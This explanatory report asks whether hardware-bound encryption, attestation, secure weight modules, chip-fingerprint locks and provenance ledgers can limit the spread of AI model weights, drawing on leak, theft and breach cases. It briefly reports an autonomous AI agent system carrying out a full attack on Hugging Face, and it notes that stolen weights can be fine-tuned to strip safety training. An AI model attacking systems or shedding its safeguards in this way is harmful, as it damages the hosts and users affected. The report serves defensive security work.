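# Can cryptographic copy limits and provenance ledgers stop model weights from proliferating?

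## Model weights, how they spread, and the controls proposed

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them, a little code and powerful enough computers can run the model. Proliferation is the spread of usable weights to people the developer did not choose to share them with. Some security researchers and AI companies hope to limit it with tools from cryptography and chip design, such as files that run only on approved machines and tamper-evident records of who holds each copy. Whether these tools would work depends largely on what weights are and how they have proliferated so far.

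### What weights are

A language model takes in text as a list of numbers, then multiplies and adds in successive layers to produce a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. For example, a unit in the network with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1 outputs 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. Different weights would give a different output. Training adjusts billions of these weights, a little at a time, to improve the model's predictions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of open models, describes weights as capturing what the model has learned.

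A copy of a weights file contains the same numbers in the same order, so it works exactly as well as the original. A laboratory that loses a vial can see that it is missing, but a developer whose weights someone has copied still has the original file and will learn of the loss, if at all, from its network logs.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, explained that a thief would want the weights more than any other file because they are the product of all the expensive inputs to training, which are computing power, data and engineering. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the arrangement of the layers, which a thief might be able to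 infer from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. These figures are from an earlier generation of models, but the weights are still valuable because running a copy costs far less than training a model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, adds that a competitor with the weights can sell the model's services at negligible extra cost.

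Size is the one physical property that seems to favour the defender. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes, and RAND expected this to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second moves that file in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. At two bytes per weight, the transfer takes about 27 minutes. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic from the machines concerned to 10 megabits a second, the one-byte file takes more than nine days. Size therefore helps a developer who limits and monitors outgoing traffic, but it delays copying only briefly on an ordinary fast connection.

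Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast weights with the techniques and design know-how behind a model. Weights are files that a company can keep on a few secured servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and it can leak in a conversation. This is a large part of why proposals for copy control begin with the weights.

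### How weights spread

Developers themselves published most of the weights in circulation. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have all released such models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes China as having embraced the practice. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties of downloadable weights, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues: more people get access, they can customise the model further, they can adapt and run it on their own machines, the developer cannot withdraw access, and the developer cannot monitor or moderate use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that there are fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard an open-weight model.

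Copy limits have no purpose once a model is public because, according to RAND, there is no longer any value in securing specific copies. Whether publication counts as proliferation is debatable, since the developer has in effect chosen to give the model to everyone. *AI governance challenges part 3*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), does count free public access as proliferation, alongside leaks and theft.

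The best-known leak came from people who had permission to hold the weights. In February 2023 Meta launched LLaMA, a language model, and let researchers apply for its weights. According to CFG, users had posted them on several websites within a week, in breach of Meta's terms. Meta relied on a promise from each recipient, and the files worked wherever they were copied. RAND counts this as a known case of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. It says there is arguably a second, from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

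Weights can also spread without the developer's consent, through theft by an employee or an intruder. In *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda drawn up with industry and government experts, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) rank insiders among the most significant risks to weights and warn that a single one could steal years of research in minutes. Their main example is a former Google engineer, since convicted, who took thousands of pages of the company's confidential AI material to benefit China. The material consisted of hardware designs and software, and the account does not mention weights. More recently, the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced charges against an OpenAI employee over the interception of spoken conversations. This case is even weaker evidence of the risk to weights, because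 the charges are allegations and concern conversations rather than files.

Outsiders can steal model weights in many ways. The RAND study counted 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The number an attacker can use depends on its resources, which RAND grades on a five-step scale from amateurs to the best-equipped states.

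A developer that guards its own premises well can still lose the weights elsewhere. Running a model for customers, which engineers call inference, means placing copies on rented chips and in shared data centres around the world. *CloakLM* points out that the file on those machines stays unchanged through millions of requests, so it is exposed in many places for a long time. Two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, illustrate the risk. In the earlier one, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), someone used internal Fireworks credentials without authorisation, and for a limited set of accounts the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports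 that in the later one criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and from there reached customers' data. Those customers depended on the security of a provider they may never have dealt with.

None of these thefts and breaches were reported to involve the finished weights of a frontier model, but they show that attackers can reach the kinds of places where such weights are stored.

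An intrusion can do harm even where there is nothing secret to take. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent system carried out an entire attack on the company, a major public host of AI models, in July 2026. The attack reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models. That was the important finding for its users, because people who download an open-weight model need to get the version the developer issued, even though the model isn't secret.

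### Encryption, keys, hashes and signatures

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can restore it. A key is a number, commonly 256 bits (32 bytes) long. A developer who encrypts a terabyte of weights can let others copy the scrambled file fairly freely, as long as those 32 bytes stay secret.

Security engineers distinguish three states in which data needs protection. Data at rest sits on a disk, data in transit moves across a network, and data in use is in a processor that is working on it. Encryption for the first two is routine. It defeats someone who walks off with a disk or taps a cable. It does little against someone who controls the machine on which the model is running, because that machine has to decrypt the weights in order to use them. The model's output comes from multiplying by the true numbers, and multiplying by scrambled ones gives nonsense. (Cryptographers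 do have methods, known as homomorphic encryption, for computing on data that stays encrypted. The extra computation has so far made them impractical for large models.)

Gekker and colleagues describe the usual answer as doing the decryption inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. Running work this way is called confidential computing. The experts they consulted ranked it fourth among priorities for AI security. Several leading developers have moved towards it: OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI chips, Anthropic has published a joint paper on confidential inference, and Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models.

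Ordinary encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so the sender must get that key to the recipient secretly. Public-key cryptography avoids this by using a linked pair of keys. The owner publishes one and keeps the other private, and in a sound scheme nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. A developer could use this method to send the decryption key for a set of encrypted weights to one particular machine over an open network, without anyone along the route being able to read it.

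A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method gives 256 bits whether the file is a sentence or a terabyte of weights. Two people with identical files get identical hashes, and if even one weight differs, the hashes will not match. A hash therefore identifies an exact file rather than a model, so a version that someone has trained a little further may behave almost the same and still have an entirely different hash.

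Model signing combines the two ideas. The developer hashes the weights and signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and the file unaltered. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, this would let users check a download without trusting the host. Signing does not limit copying, because a pirated copy carries the same valid signature as the original.

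### The three controls

A copy limit lets a developer restrict the number of places where a model's weights will decrypt, and so the number of usable copies. No cryptography can stop a person from duplicating the encrypted file. The strictest version is the secure weight module, a proposed tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and run the model, with no function for exporting the weights. Its development is also on Gekker and colleagues' list of priorities, in eighth place. RAND's study observes that most people who work with a model never need to read the full weights, so a company can take the milder step of giving them an interface that returns answers without handing over the file.

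Attestation lets a developer check what hardware and software a remote machine is using. Without it, a developer who sends weights to a distant data centre has only the operator's word for this. The processor holds a private signing key and uses it to sign a statement of what the hardware is and what software it has loaded, usually identifying the software by a hash. The developer checks the signature against keys that the chip's manufacturer vouches for and compares the hash with that of software it has approved. In most designs, the decryption key is released only if this check succeeds. The developer must find out in some other way whether the software has flaws and what the operator means to do with the model's answers.

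A provenance ledger is a tamper-evident record of who issued a set of weights, who holds it and what others have derived from it. Honest holders can use the ledger to show that their copy is legitimate, and buyers can use it to check a seller's claim. However, a thief will not record a stolen copy, and the copy will run just as well without an entry. To link an unrecorded copy to the ledger, an investigator needs a fingerprint, which is a natural or planted feature of the model that can identify a copy or descendant even when its hash has changed.

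The LLaMA leak shows how these controls differ. If Meta had been able to impose a copy limit, the files it sent to approved researchers would not have worked on other people's machines, but the researchers would have needed approved hardware and could not have handled the weights as they liked. Attestation would have let Meta check each researcher's machine before sending it a key. A ledger, with a separate fingerprint in each researcher's copy, might have shown whose copy had reached the websites, but only after the files had spread widely.

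Supporters of hardware binding argue that a thief cannot use an encrypted file without its key. Those who favour ledgers and fingerprints argue that holders take more care when a leak can be traced to them, and that users can tell genuine weights from altered ones. Critics who have seen copy protection fail on films and games reply that one successful break is enough, because it produces a copy as good as the original that anyone can share. Others object that the controls burden every legitimate user but may only slightly hinder a skilled thief. Still others think that guarding the file misses much of the problem, because ability can pass from one model to another by distillation, the training of a model on another's outputs. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, six China-based firms did this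 on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

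## The case for binding weights to approved hardware

Model weights are easy to copy. In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, a survey that applies ideas from computer design to AI, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) compare a model with a computer chip. A chip's secrets lie in the manufacturing process, so a rival who buys one cannot cheaply make another. A model's weights have no such protection, which Lin and colleagues regard as the main reason companies with leading models sell answers over the internet and keep the weights to themselves. Hardware binding would give weights some of the chip's physical protection. A developer could send the file almost anywhere, because it would work only on machines the developer had approved.

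### Why supporters want hardware to enforce the limit

A developer might try to do this in software alone. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) defines the requirements for such a model. Anyone could download it, but each question would need a permission token that only the owner could issue. With a valid token, the answer would stay within a small, fixed distance of the original model's, and without one it would differ by more than a second, larger distance. The simplest design puts a check in front of the model and returns nothing if the token is invalid. It fails because the user has the whole file and can delete the check.

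Cheng and colleagues prove that the check can be built inseparably into the model if a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation works for that model. The technique scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Cheng and colleagues expect a full version to need years of research, and they compare the task to the decades of work on homomorphic encryption. They also prove that no scheme can resist an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted queries. For now, a lock on a downloaded model has to rely on something the user cannot edit, and a processor with its own secret key is the obvious candidate.

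Supporters also consider the loss of weights worse than most breaches because it is permanent. A developer can close the account of someone who misuses a model over the internet, but cannot recall a stolen file. Much of a model's safety training lies in the weights, and Gekker and colleagues warn that a thief could remove it and pass on an unrestricted version. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to undermine the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

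Ordinary defences are weakest when a model runs on someone else's machine. According to Gekker and colleagues, protected hardware would let companies run closed models on machines they do not own, including a customer's own servers, so a customer with sensitive records could use a leading model without sending those records to the model's developer. They also expect a competitive benefit. Companies pay for many security measures that outsiders cannot check, but attestation would let a company prove what it has done, and rivals might then feel pressure to match it.

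Gomes argues from the position of countries that cannot train leading models. If governments restrict access to weights and offer no alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved services and models that nobody supervises. One piece of evidence is a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which the US Department of Justice broke up. Gomes would let weights circulate widely and enforce conditions on the chips that run them.

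The smuggling case supports only part of that argument. It shows that people find ways around restrictions, but also that powerful chips can reach buyers who would ignore any rule about their use. Gomes accepts that older chips will stay outside such a system for years, and compares the controls to door locks, which are worth having even though they don't prevent every burglary.

### From encrypted file to running model

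Suppose a hospital wants to run a closed model on its own server. In *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, Vinjam and Narukulla (2025) describe how a developer could license the weights to that one machine. They want models to run on personal computers and office workstations instead of in data centres, which would mean shipping weights to many customers.

The developer encrypts the weights with a random key and puts the encrypted file where the hospital can download it. The hospital's server starts the approved software inside its trusted execution environment, and the processor signs an attestation report. The developer checks the signature and the software's hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) adds a third check: the report must include a random number that the checker has just sent, so that no one can reuse a report from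 an earlier, legitimate start.

If the report passes, the developer's key server encrypts the model's key with the public key of the hospital's trusted execution environment. In Vinjam and Narukulla's design, the encrypted key travels in a licence token that also contains the machine's hardware identifier. Only that machine can decrypt the key. It then decrypts the weights straight into the program that runs the model and does not save them to disk in readable form. A second machine cannot use copies of the token and the encrypted weights, because its identifier will not match.

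This design is published. The two present the wider architecture as a candidate for an open standard, and Vinjam has patent applications pending on several of its components.

Keeping the decrypted weights in protected memory, the last step, matters as much as delivering the key. In many phones and small devices, the main processor and the AI accelerator (the chip that does the model's arithmetic) share the same memory, so both can read the weights. In *Tessera*, Naskar (2026) tested this on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and similar machines. Naskar recovered every byte of three small models from memory with no special exploit, using only the administrator rights that a device's owner normally has. Encrypting the files on disk would not have prevented this.

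Tessera, Naskar's proposed remedy, puts a decryption engine between the accelerator and the shared memory, which holds only encrypted weights. The engine decrypts the weights 64 bytes at a time as the accelerator fetches them. The decrypted weights exist only in the accelerator's own small memory, which the hardware wipes whenever the device switches tasks. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key that no software can read. A developer wraps the model's key together with a hash that identifies one approved application, so the key works only on that chip and for that application.

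Nobody has manufactured a Tessera chip. Naskar measured existing processors, modelled the rest and projected almost no loss of speed. The design assumes that attackers do not open the chip, disturb its operation or tamper with it at the factory. It covers encrypted files of up to 256 gibibytes (about 275 gigabytes), which is ample for a phone but roughly a quarter the size of a model with a trillion one-byte weights.

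Other researchers have tried to work within the protected memory that processors already have, which is often too small for a large model. Gomes describes two such methods, DistilLock and TBNet. DistilLock keeps the original model in protected memory and passes most of the heavy arithmetic, in disguised form, to an ordinary graphics chip. TBNet splits a substitute model into protected and unprotected branches and lets information flow only towards the protected branch. This reduces the protected memory required by a factor of up to 2.45. Gomes considers this general kind of protection workable now for smaller models. To work for frontier models, it would have to extend reliably from the main processor to the accelerators.

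### Why releasing keys does not count copies

A developer who releases keys in this way knows how many machines have received one, but the number of working copies may be higher. An operator might run two instances of the approved software on the same processor, and both would be genuine and could use the same key. One licence could also support two copies if the hospital reports that a server has failed and receives a key for its replacement, but the old server still works.

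Old backups cause a related problem. If the protected program records that its licence has ended, an operator who saved its encrypted state the day before could restore that version, which has no such record. Encryption does not prevent this, known as a rollback, because the old state is authentic. A system that limits copies therefore needs memory that the operator cannot rewind, such as a counter that only goes up, and a rule about which copy is live.

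Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026), in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, built such a system, called Keyfort, for cars and small connected devices. They were concerned about drivers who might bypass a paid feature or a speed limit, and owners who need to move their data to a replacement part. Trusted execution environments usually encrypt a program's saved state with a key tied to one processor and one version of the program, which stops theft but makes legitimate transfers difficult. According to Wilde and colleagues, a program can currently be transferred only by taking its code, state and keys out of protection.

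Keyfort moves a program without exposing it and leaves only one copy active, the new one if the move succeeds or the old one if it fails. After a device installs a new version of the software, it rejects every earlier version, so an operator cannot go back to one with a known flaw. The prototype adds about 750 lines of code to the trusted software of processors based on RISC-V, an open chip design. Moving a program with no more than 16 kilobytes of saved state interrupted it for 0.7 seconds.

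A terabyte of weights is about 60 million times larger than that. The difference may matter less than it seems, since the encrypted weights could be transferred separately and only the key and licence record would need Keyfort's protection. Still, the tests did not include anything close to a frontier model.

*Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) presents TALOS, a system for moving running programs between data centres and smaller machines closer to users. TALOS gives each running program exactly one identity and blocks attempts to start unauthorised duplicates. After a move, it also compares the program's requests to the operating system with the pattern expected from the approved version, whereas ordinary attestation covers only what the machine loaded at the start. A trusted organiser has to enrol each machine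 once, after which programs can move between enrolled machines without its help. The prototypes build on Intel's SGX and on Keystone, the RISC-V system that Keyfort also extends. Both are protections for general-purpose processors, whereas large models run mainly on accelerators.

Gomes proposes to make these techniques mandatory for the most capable models. The rule would cover models trained with more computation than a threshold set at roughly the level of current frontier models. Each model would have to be tied to attested instances, and nobody could create more instances without authorisation. Gomes calls this "single-instance semantics", which must mean that each permitted copy has its own approved place to run and cannot multiply there. It cannot sensibly mean one copy worldwide, because a company that serves millions of people needs thousands of running copies. Gomes says that TALOS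 and Keyfort supply part of the technical foundation, which is fair, since both are prototypes designed for other purposes.

The same proposal would require governed hardware to report its status regularly. A machine that missed a report would lose some capabilities but would not shut down immediately. For military or industrial systems that are never connected to the internet, Gomes suggests licences that the hardware can check by itself and that someone renews periodically, if necessary by carrying the new licence to the site.

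*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how offline licences could work. Each licence would allow a chip to do a certain amount of computation, which a meter on the chip would record. When the allowance ran out, the chip would slow down or stop. The issuer would sign every licence, and the chip would hold the matching public key in memory that its owner could not change, so forged licences would fail. Licences would also carry rising serial numbers, and a chip that had used number 7 would reject number 6, so its owner could not reuse old licences. Each licence would work only on the chip it named.

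A licence of this sort limits a chip regardless of which model it is running. Combined with attested key release, however, it would turn permission to use the weights into something like a lease. If each licence covered about a month of normal work, a developer who stopped renewing it could expect the machine to become unusable for the model within about a month, even without a connection to the machine. Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock functions already present in their processors, is a commercial precedent. O'Gara and colleagues list several unsolved problems for AI chips, including which kind of activity to meter and how to verify licences across hundreds of thousands of chips.

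### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues doubt that trusted execution environments can protect weights from the best-equipped states, which rank at the top of RAND's scale of attackers. Even an advanced installation depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The secure weight module would replace those components with a single purpose-built device.

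An ordinary AI server needs an operating system, drivers and often a hypervisor, software that divides one machine among several users. The module would have none of these, and its circuits would perform only the operations needed to run a model. One part of its memory would hold the weights and could be written only once, by the developer, while a second part would hold questions, intermediate results and answers. Fixed pathways would let the weights take part in the arithmetic without entering that second part. An independent monitor would watch for operations not on the permitted list, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would detect intrusion and erase the module's secrets. Before loading any weights, the developer would use attestation to check that the module was genuine and correctly set up.

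People outside the device could only submit a question, receive an answer, and possibly use a few other functions. Gekker and colleagues suggest limiting the detail in each answer, for instance by returning only the most likely tokens instead of a score for every token, because outputs reveal something about the model. They compare the module to the hardware security modules that hold cryptographic keys. Decades of research support the claim that those devices can use a key without revealing it, but no similar body of work exists for AI models. Existing modules also contain fairly simple chips, while this one would have to enclose what is in effect a full AI accelerator.

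The main attraction of a chip with a short list of fixed operations is its simplicity. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a device has a given security property, but this is probably impractical for a modern graphics processor with billions of transistors. Gekker and colleagues think such a proof might be more realistic for the simpler chip.

They aim to keep the loss of performance below 10 per cent, and expect the accelerator to be harder to design than the security features. Leading firms have estimated that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take between 18 months and four years to develop. Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years from production. These are forecasts for a device that nobody has built, and some practical problems remain. Every change to the module's internal software alters what it attests, so engineers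 would have to repair flaws without breaking the check. They would also need error reports that help them find faults without revealing anything about the weights. Someone would also have to hold the keys. In today's trusted execution environments the hardware manufacturer usually holds them, which developers or governments might not accept for their most valuable models.

Some of the agenda's twelve authors have disclosed commercial interests. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and assessment to AI laboratories and governments, and two of them co-founded it and hold equity. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that develops monitoring tools for AI agents. The disclosure connects these businesses to the recommendations on testing, auditing, standards and agents,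 but does not mention the weight module. Readers therefore have less reason to suspect self-interest in this proposal than in the ones about testing, although Irregular benefits generally if AI companies take security more seriously.

A developer can also use more familiar equipment to confine weights to one place. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for the highest level of protection, calls for "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that contain every system with direct access to the weights. Each enclave sits in a single building. Authorised software can run inside, but answers can leave only through a link with limited outgoing capacity. Staff who need to move more data than the link allows must carry it on encrypted drives. No network may connect two enclaves directly, which makes it difficult for a company to train one model across several sites. The standard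 treats this as a key open question.

### Locks that depend on a particular chip

Some researchers have tried to make model weights useless on unapproved hardware without relying on a protected area. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues tested two approaches, which they call soft and hard locking. They assumed that the thief has the weights file and knows the model's architecture but has no approved machine.

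Soft locking takes advantage of the fact that chips handle numbers differently. Some work best with low-precision numbers, and some run faster if many of the weights are zero. Clifford and colleagues trained models to do well under the conditions of the approved hardware and badly under others. In ordinary training, the aim is to reduce a model's loss, which measures its error. They minimised the following sum instead:

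approved loss + λ × (ε − unapproved loss)²

The first term rewards accuracy on the approved hardware. The second, weighted by λ, pushes the error on other hardware towards a chosen high value, ε.

In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten categories, half of the locked model's weights were zero. It classified 94 per cent of the pictures correctly in the approved setting and about 10 per cent in the other, which is no better than guessing. The lock had not reduced its accuracy in the approved setting. The method worked poorly when the two settings were similar. With two different 8-bit number formats, accuracy in the approved setting fell to 47 per cent, and accuracy in the other was only 6 percentage points lower.

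A soft lock mainly slows unauthorised use rather than preventing it, because an unapproved chip can imitate the approved conditions. When Clifford and colleagues imitated them while running the language model OPT, speed fell from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens a second. A thief could make up the difference by using twice as many chips.

In hard locking, the developer encrypts the weights using a fingerprint of the approved machine as the key, in this case some physical peculiarity of its hardware. The strength of the lock depends largely on how many fingerprints are possible. The timing of operations on a graphics chip gives fewer than 20 bits, or at most about a million possibilities. Each guess took about 1.3 seconds to test on the small model in the study, so a single computer could try them all in about 16 days. The pattern that appears in a chip's memory when it is switched on gives more than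 256 bits, which is too many possibilities to guess, but reading that pattern requires support in the chip's built-in software that manufacturers do not yet provide.

Clifford and colleagues also looked for a way to scramble weights so that a wrong key still produces plausible-looking ones. With standard encryption, a wrong key yields numbers that are statistically unlike real weights, so a thief can discard it quickly. Their preferred method reshapes the weights before encrypting them, so the thief has to run the model to test each guess. Unlocking happens only when the machine loads the weights. It took about a second for the small models, and the time would grow in proportion to model size.

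These locks are meant to stop a thief who lacks an approved machine. They offer little protection against the machine's owner, because the decrypted weights end up in its ordinary memory. One way to narrow that gap is to do the arithmetic in the same component that supplies the key. *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (2023) describes a grid of memory cells whose tiny manufacturing differences produce a unique response to each electrical test. The developer records a response, uses it to encrypt the weights, and sends the encrypted file with the test. The chip repeats the test to recover the key, then stores the decrypted weights in the same grid, which also performs the multiplications.

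Taalas, a chip company, binds weights to hardware as tightly as possible by building them into the circuits. Its HC1 chip contains the 8 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and nobody can rewrite them. Lin and colleagues report that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a graphics processor. The company delivers no weights file, and it supplies only as many copies of the model as it manufactures chips. A customer who wants a newer model has to buy a new chip.

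The HC1 is good evidence that a company can manufacture such a chip, but weak evidence about security. Anyone can already download Llama 3.1 8B, so the chip has no secret to protect. A model with a trillion weights would also be 125 times as large as Llama 3.1 8B.

### What is in use by late 2026

The components are at very different stages of development. The table below lists the main thing each still needs before it could protect a frontier model.

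| Component | Stage reached | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation and encrypted memory | On sale in processors and some AI accelerators | Common formats that work across manufacturers |
| Attested key release as a licence for weights | Published design that uses existing parts | Agreement on who holds the keys |
| Protection against cloning and rollback | Prototypes on general-purpose processors | Versions for AI accelerators |
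| Decryption inside the accelerator | Design with projected speeds | A manufactured chip |
| Locks based on chip fingerprints | Tests on small models | Access to strong fingerprints |
| Weights fixed in silicon | Working chip for one small public model | Much greater capacity |
| Metered licences for AI chips | Proposal, with a precedent in ordinary processors | Reliable meters |
| Secure weight module | Proposal | The accelerator, enclosure and interface |

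Companies have made the most progress with confidential computing. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor to offer it, according to Lin and colleagues, and Gekker and colleagues also list products from Intel, AMD and Amazon. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service, Azure Confidential AI Inferencing, that runs a language model inside a protected virtual machine. Microsoft publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions, and attestation lets customers check that they are getting approved versions. Anthropic's published approach to confidential inference also covers the privacy of users' questions and the model's answers.

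Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI are working together to bring confidential computing to everyday use of models on Azure, and that Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on Amazon's cloud. They warn that a substantial gap remains between demonstrations and production systems. Frontier safety policies call for stronger security once a model reaches a certain level of capability, and confidential computing is one possible way to provide it.

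The same hardware can protect both customers' data and model weights, but these are different goals. A hospital benefits if the cloud company cannot read its questions, and the developer benefits if that company cannot read the weights. Neither benefit requires limiting the number of copies, and the accounts of the Microsoft and Anthropic systems describe privacy and verification but don't mention a copy limit.

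Running closed models on customers' own premises would be a stronger test, because the developer would be trying to keep out the person who physically controls the machine. Gekker and colleagues present this, along with running models on internet providers' equipment, as an opportunity that confidential computing creates, not as an established practice.

Protection for training is further behind. Most work on confidential computing for AI has focused on running finished models, although a training cluster holds the same weights and the unfinished versions saved during training. Gekker and colleagues list protected training among the projects still to be done. Until someone completes it, even a developer that releases its model only to attested machines will have readable copies of the weights on its own training systems.

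## The case for recording and tracing every copy

Hardware binding does not cover the readable copies on a developer's training systems, or those that partners need to work with directly. A provenance ledger would give investigators somewhere to start if one of these copies leaked, although it would not lock the copies.

### A ledger with four entries

Suppose a developer trains a base model and licenses it to a hospital and a bank. The hospital then trains its copy further on medical notes, a process called fine-tuning.

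The developer hashes the base model's weights, signs the hash with its private key and enters the hash and signature in a log. It then prepares a copy for each customer, altering a few weights so that each copy has a different hash and can be traced to its customer if it appears on a website. The changes are too small to affect the answers much. The log entry for each copy names the customer and gives the base model's hash as the parent. When a hospital fine-tunes its licensed copy, it hashes the new weights, signs the hash with its own key and names the licensed copy as the parent.

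The ledger would then look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Model | Hash | Parent's hash | Holder | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base model | 7c1e | none | Developer | Developer |
| 2 | Hospital's licensed copy | 3fa9 | 7c1e | Hospital | Developer |
| 3 | Bank's licensed copy | b204 | 7c1e | Bank | Developer |
| 4 | Hospital's medical model | e58d | 3fa9 | Hospital | Hospital |

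Someone who receives the medical model can hash it, find entry 4 and follow the parent hashes back through entry 2 to the developer's original.

The log must be append-only: people can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones unnoticed. One way to do this is for each entry to include a hash of the entry before it. If the log's operator deleted entry 3, the hash in entry 4 would no longer match. The operator could recalculate entry 4 and every entry after it, so outsiders need to keep a copy of the latest hash and check it against the log from time to time. Large logs arrange their hashes in a tree, which lets a user confirm that an entry is among a million others with only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

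The parent links are weaker evidence than the hashes because nobody can work out the parent's hash from the fine-tuned weights. The signature on entry 4 proves that the hospital named entry 2 as the parent, but not that the hospital was telling the truth. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends treating every signed statement as a claim. Users decide which signers to trust and can stop trusting any that turn out to have lied.

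### Model signing in practice

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, already offers developers a common format for the signing step, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. The signer hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the method works with any model format. CoSAI adds that a signer can hash the parts of a very large file in parallel.

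Anyone who steals a long-lived signing key can sign malicious models with it. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids this risk by issuing certificates that soon expire. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, receives a certificate and signs the model, and Sigstore records the signing in a public log. OMS works with Sigstore or with conventional keys.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. According to CoSAI, this made NGC the first major model hub to offer verifiable signatures at scale. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face users could sign their changes, but the site did not publish their public keys, so outsiders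 had to rely on the site's own check of each signature.

OpenSSF points out that nothing on a public hub shows whether an uploaded model is the one its developers meant to train. An insider could have altered it between the end of training and the upload, so CoSAI advises developers to sign the model at both points.

CoSAI defines three levels of maturity, the most basic of which is signing individual models. At the second level, organisations link each model to its parents, as in the hospital example. At the third, they also sign details of the training that software can check against a policy. The format OpenSSF published in June 2025 reserved space for extra information of this kind but did not yet support it.

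These signatures also don't show who holds copies of a model. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that Sigstore's log records who signed a file but not which site distributed it, so a file on two sites has the same signature on both. Downloading a signed model adds no entry to the log. CoSAI lists detecting unauthorised distribution as a benefit of signing, but its example is someone who releases a model and attributes it to another company. A signature can expose that impersonation but can't reveal that a genuine file has reached the wrong person.

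Most of the public record of which model came from which is unsigned and voluntary. Of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, only 29.6 per cent listed a base model and 7.1 per cent listed their training data, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Some models may list no base model because they were trained from scratch, but that can't explain the missing training data, since every trained model has some.

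Even a careful developer's signature often doesn't cover the file that people use. People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four. Someone other than the developer usually makes this version, and its hash differs from the original's. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file. A match would prove that the file came from the original model, without requiring trust in whoever converted it.

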